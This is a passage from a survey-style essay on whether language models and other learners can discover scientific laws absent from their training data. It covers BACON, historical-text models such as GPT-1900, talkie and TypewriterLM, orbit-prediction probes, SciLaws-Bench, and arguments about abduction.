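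Children are a closer comparison, because each child learns to speak and act like other people from a finite number of examples, in a few years, with a brain that uses about as much power as a light bulb. If the theorem as it stands applied to human behaviour, it would also apply to children. Children presumably succeed because they inherit suitable biases and can act on the world as well as observe it.

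## Tests of whether models can discover what their data leave out

A learner could imitate people perfectly without ever discovering anything they don't already know. Scientific discovery is therefore a harder test of how far a learner can go beyond its data. In the 1970s and 1980s, Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote a series of programs called BACON, which rediscovered known laws from tables of measurements by searching for combinations of variables that stay constant. If two quantities rose together, BACON divided one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. For example, let D be a planet's distance from the Sun and P the time it takes to orbit the Sun, both relative to the Earth's.

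| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

The planets' distances from the Sun (D) and orbital periods (P) rise together, so the program tries D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states. But people had chosen the variables, and someone who believed that the planets circled the Earth would not have included their distance from the Sun.

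### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nobody chooses the variables in this test, and using old text lets researchers check what the model could have read. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that recent claims about language models deriving new science can't be refuted, partly because nobody outside the companies that train the models can search the training data to see whether a finding is new.

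The cutoff year affects what the test measures. In 1907, Einstein published the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, and he returned to it in 1911. A model trained on everything written up to 1911 would have this idea in its data and would mainly need to find the mathematics for it. With a cutoff of 1906, the model would also have to come up with the idea.

Several groups have trained models on old text, but none of the models is close to passing such a test. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and learned from 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words), nominally from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained by reinforcement learning to explain observations that 19th-century physics couldn't, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This is easier than what Einstein did, because the model doesn't have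 to notice the problem. That version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

These scores are weak evidence of discovery, because later physics could have reached the model through its training texts or its rewards. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard base model's data include some text from after 1900, and *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* adds that the physics models were trained further on texts from before 1905. Those texts could include Max Planck's 1900 proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts, which he made to explain the radiation of hot bodies, one of the problems in the test. Hla has since trained a stricter version on pre-1900 physics texts only. The rewards could also have passed on later physics, because whoever decides which explanations to reward has to know the right answer.

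The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tested whether it could learn to program in Python, a language created decades after its cutoff. They showed it a few Python functions as examples, then gave it 100 attempts at each of a set of standard problems. It solved far fewer than a model of the same design trained on the web. All its correct programs were either one simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests it had some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Among models of this kind, performance improved slowly but steadily with size.

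talkie also knows things it shouldn't. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed some of his laws with several wrong dates. Some later text had evidently slipped through the filter.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over such leaks. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers and modern editors' notes, which scanned books can contain, from the 54 billion tokens used to train their model, TypewriterLM. Teaching a model to answer questions can also cause leaks, because developers usually use answers written by living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". When they tested the model on descriptions of events from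 different periods, it gave lower probabilities to later events, while a modern model gave about the same probability to events from all periods. They did not give TypewriterLM a discovery task, and they concede that removing every leak from scanned text remains difficult.

They also compared the historical models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren that has no connection with Chollet's ARC-AGI.

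| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Tokens of text | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4%. Some of the difference must come from questions about things unknown before 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between talkie and its modern counterpart shrank by about half. They suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest.

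### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton explained their motion by a force that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits accurately can also discover such a law. They simulated 10 million solar systems that obey Newton's laws exactly and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position, even for solar systems it had never seen.

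They then trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all, and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the same search was run on a model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

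Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive-bias probe. It tests what a network assumes when it has to learn something new from a few examples. Suppose a network has learned to predict movements along a row of five positions. Vafa compares this, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, to a frog hopping between lily pads and calling out "right", "left" or "stay". The probe has three steps:

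1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a few sequences of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. See which labels the network gives to other sequences, and repeat with new random labels.

In a row of pads, the moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both lead from the leftmost pad to the second. A network that tracks position should always give these two sequences the same label, and should often give different labels to sequences that end on different pads. A transformer and an LSTM trained on such sequences always predicted legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same pad alike, and the LSTM scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 means no useful bias and 1 is perfect.

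The results for the board game Othello were worse. After training on 20 million games, a transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than an untrained network, and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, against 0.84 for the untrained network. Predicting the next move doesn't require knowing the whole board, and training had taught the transformer to group together boards that allow the same next moves. Networks trained further to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still had the correct set of legal moves.

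The orbit experiment has a similar explanation. A network given hundreds of past positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it without calculating a force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure remains unclear, and examines the transformer's inductive biases as a possible cause. Such biases can affect whether a network learns the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation in 2023 from a network trained on orbits, after building Newton's laws of motion into its design.

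The force test is also partly unfair. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. Even a physicist who knew Newton's laws couldn't work out the size of the force from the recorded positions without some examples of forces for the same planet. But the positions do show how the force changes with distance, so missing information doesn't explain why three of the network's five formulas left distance out.

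Another possible objection is that a network might contain the right information but fail to use it when trained on a new task. Researchers often look for such information directly, by trying to read the state of the board from a network's internal numbers. Vafa and colleagues reply that many things may be readable there, and that this doesn't show which of them the network uses. Their method measures whether what a network has learned helps with new problems, as a scientific theory should, but it can't show that the network has no trace of the theory. A result for a network of this size, trained only on positions, also tells us little about large models that have read physics textbooks and can run their own calculations.

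### Finding laws in real and altered worlds

In September 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues tested large language models on SciLaws-Bench, their collection of 118 problems from six sciences (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*). Each model could use Python to analyse data and had up to 30 turns to find a formula.

In one half of the test, models looked for formulas that predict real measurements better than the published formulas do. The score is 1 − ½ · (the model's error / the error of the best published formula), or an equivalent, so a formula as good as the best published one gets 50% and one with 20% less error gets 60%. A separate validity score measures how many known scientific constraints the formula satisfies.

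In the other half, Huang and colleagues replaced the real system with a simulation that follows an altered law. For instance, they might add a term to a published formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake. The model starts without data, chooses which measurements to make, and must find the altered law. It scores 50% if it recovers only the published formula and 100% if it recovers the complete altered law.

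| Model | Fit to real data | Validity | Altered laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51.3% | 82.9% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4% | 78.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 56.0% | 33.5% |

Remembering a published law helped models recover its published form but not the alteration made to it. Huang and colleagues asked each model to write down the published formula after seeing only a description of the variables. All fourteen models could recall the formula for 11 problems, and none could for 46. On average, models recovered at least the published form in 92% of the problems that all could recall and 61% of those that none could, but they recovered the complete altered law in only 12 to 13% of either group. With the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a liquid absorbs light, every model found the published form and none found the complete altered law.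 GPT-6 recovered 42% of all the altered laws, and 39% of those whose published form no model could recall. The altered laws were new and the model had to infer them from its own measurements, so the best current models can discover some regularities that their training data don't contain.

A close fit was a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models produced formulas for the same problem and one fitted better, that formula was also the more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties in validity as half. On a problem in nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist.

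Models also had trouble choosing among their own formulas. Weaker models often tried formulas as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones. When GPT-5.4-mini had to pick the best of five of its own formulas, 60% of the time another of the five was better than its choice on fit or validity and at least as good on the other measure.

Huang and colleagues chose the variables, as BACON's developers did. Their altered laws are also variations on known formulas, so a model that finds one has added a term to a theory without introducing a new concept such as curved space.

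### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (November 2026), connect a model's ability to discover things with how many facts appear exactly once in its training data. They start from a method for estimating how much one hasn't seen yet. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet recorded is about 12%. If every species had turned up many times, few would be left to find.

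A language model that outputs statements about as often as they are true of its source must therefore give some probability to statements it hasn't seen. Kalai and Vempala showed that this makes it state falsehoods, because nearly all unseen statements are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that in science the data make some unseen statements plausible. They assume that each of these candidates is true with a probability between α and β. The probability that the model outputs a true statement from outside its training data is then at most

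β · (μ + c + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N)).

Here μ is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, c measures how far the model departs from the right frequencies, N is the number of examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof combines three points: the model's probability for unseen statements is close to their true frequency, the facts that appear once give an estimate of that frequency, and at most a fraction β of the probability given to candidates falls on true ones.

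The share of the model's statements that are discoveries also has a lower bound of roughly α · (1 − ρ) · (μ − c), where ρ is the share of its unseen statements that are implausible. If μ is 20%, α is 10%, β is 50%, ρ is one half and the other terms are negligible, then between 1% and 10% of the model's statements will be discoveries. If every candidate has a 20% chance of being true, the model will also produce, on average, four plausible falsehoods for each discovery.

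To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two language models to propose a material's chemical formula from its elements, properties and structure. The training materials came from a database as it was in November 2024, and the test materials were added between then and September 2025. For each model, they made training sets in which the share of examples with a unique combination of elements ranged from 0 to 100%. The higher this share, the more often the models proposed exactly the right formula for the new materials. They found the same when models proposed changes to DNA to produce a given activity in cells.

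To test whether the models had simply benefited from seeing more combinations of elements, the researchers built further training sets, each with 10,000 examples of the same 5,000 combinations. In one set each combination appeared twice, while in another 4,000 appeared once and the remaining 1,000 six times each. The models still discovered more when more combinations appeared only once. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained on the same examples three or five times, which had also made the models worse calibrated.

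The experiment is good evidence that one-off examples are valuable, but it doesn't fit the theorem exactly. In the theorem, the share of facts seen once indicates how much of the source remains unseen. The researchers set that share themselves by choosing the examples, while the materials left to discover stayed the same. A formula that is new to the database may also have appeared earlier in a journal. More importantly for the Einstein test, each discovery here is another item of a familiar kind. The upper bound also barely constrains a system that searches for answers and checks them before stating any, because such a system doesn't reproduce the frequencies in its data, so c can be close to 1.

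### Conjecture and the missing jump

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that current language models could not have invented general relativity because they lack abduction, which is forming new hypotheses to explain something. Someone who sees a wet street and supposes that it rained overnight is using abduction. Zahavy thinks models have mastered induction, finding patterns in data, and are close to mastering deduction, working out what follows from given premises. He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it could not have come up with those assumptions itself.

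Zahavy argues that the data gave little reason to seek a new theory. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being accelerated matches the pull of gravity on it, as Newton's theory assumed. The only known discrepancy was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist releases seem to fall, all at the same rate, as they would on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks this idea came from imagined physical sensation, which a model trained on text doesn't have. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and run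 such thought experiments.

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems featured in the argument over brains, argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nobody ever derives a theory from data. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people guess, then use criticism and experiments to eliminate bad guesses. On this view, a machine that only extracts patterns from data would not create knowledge, however much data it had. But Deutsch does not rule out thinking machines, since he also believes that a computer could do whatever a brain does.

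The usual reply is that compression and search can produce hypotheses too. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every computable theory, and BACON finds formulas by trying combinations. Deutsch's account even resembles such a search, since guessing supplies candidates and criticism discards them. But there are about 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, so blind guessing would never reach a good theory of that length. The jump Zahavy describes may just be whatever makes a good candidate turn up early. If so, the question is whether a model can learn a bias that does this.

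Zahavy answers the compression view by arguing that a program looking for the shortest description would have added a hidden planet to Newton's theory instead of trying curved space, because curved space made physics more complicated before it made it simpler. This objection is fair for a program that accepts only immediate improvements, but a search can keep a complicated idea for a while to see where it leads. Compression also gives some reason to look for a new theory even when predictions are accurate. By 1911 physicists had a theory in which nothing travels faster than light, and another in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. A single description of both would have had to remove the contradiction. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could notice this conflict, but doubts it would find the remedy.

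His claim that the remedy needs bodily experience is the weakest part of his case. Newton wrote in 1687 that bodies which all accelerate equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if they weren't accelerating, so the main idea in Einstein's thought experiment was already available in words. Einstein extended it to all of physics, including light. Physical intuition may have helped him do so, but that doesn't show that nothing else could.

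Zahavy also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles require an abductive leap, since each provides too few examples for statistics. If so, language models' recent gains on them are hard to reconcile with a structural inability to form hypotheses. However, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduces a test of whether models can infer hidden explanations for observed behaviour, and its title implies that they cannot. The results of SciLaws-Bench suggest that weaker models, at least, struggle as much with evaluating hypotheses as with forming them, because they had good formulas and discarded them.

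### What a failed Einstein test would show

If talkie were asked for a theory of gravity and produced nonsense, we would learn almost nothing about abduction. Its best programs are one line long, so it could not carry out the years of calculation that Einstein needed, even if it had the right idea. We could check this by giving the model Einstein's assumptions and asking it to derive the consequences. Its failure would support Zahavy only if it could derive them but never proposed the assumptions itself. Even then the evidence would be limited, because nearly every physicist of the time had the same literature and failed to find the theory.

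A series of easier targets would be more informative. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions and discoveries made soon after a model's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Turing's paper of 1936 and the photocopying process patented in 1942. If larger historical models became much better at reasoning but came no closer to any of these, that would count against the idea that models become able to make discoveries as they grow. If they managed small steps first and larger ones later, failure at general relativity would seem to reflect the size of the step rather than an inability to make discoveries.

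A success would be stronger evidence, but a false success is easier to produce by accident. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, as the Roosevelt example shows. People who already know the theory might also pick the one promising answer out of thousands and overlook the rest. Researchers can reduce the first risk by publishing the training text, as Luo and colleagues did, so that others can search it. To address the second, they need to have the model select its own best answer before anyone grades it.

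The supply of old text limits how large these models can usefully become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. There is less text from before 1911. Matching today's best models may therefore require other training that contains no later physics, such as games and formal proofs. The proofs would have to include the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had already worked out by 1901 and which Einstein learned from Marcel Grossmann.
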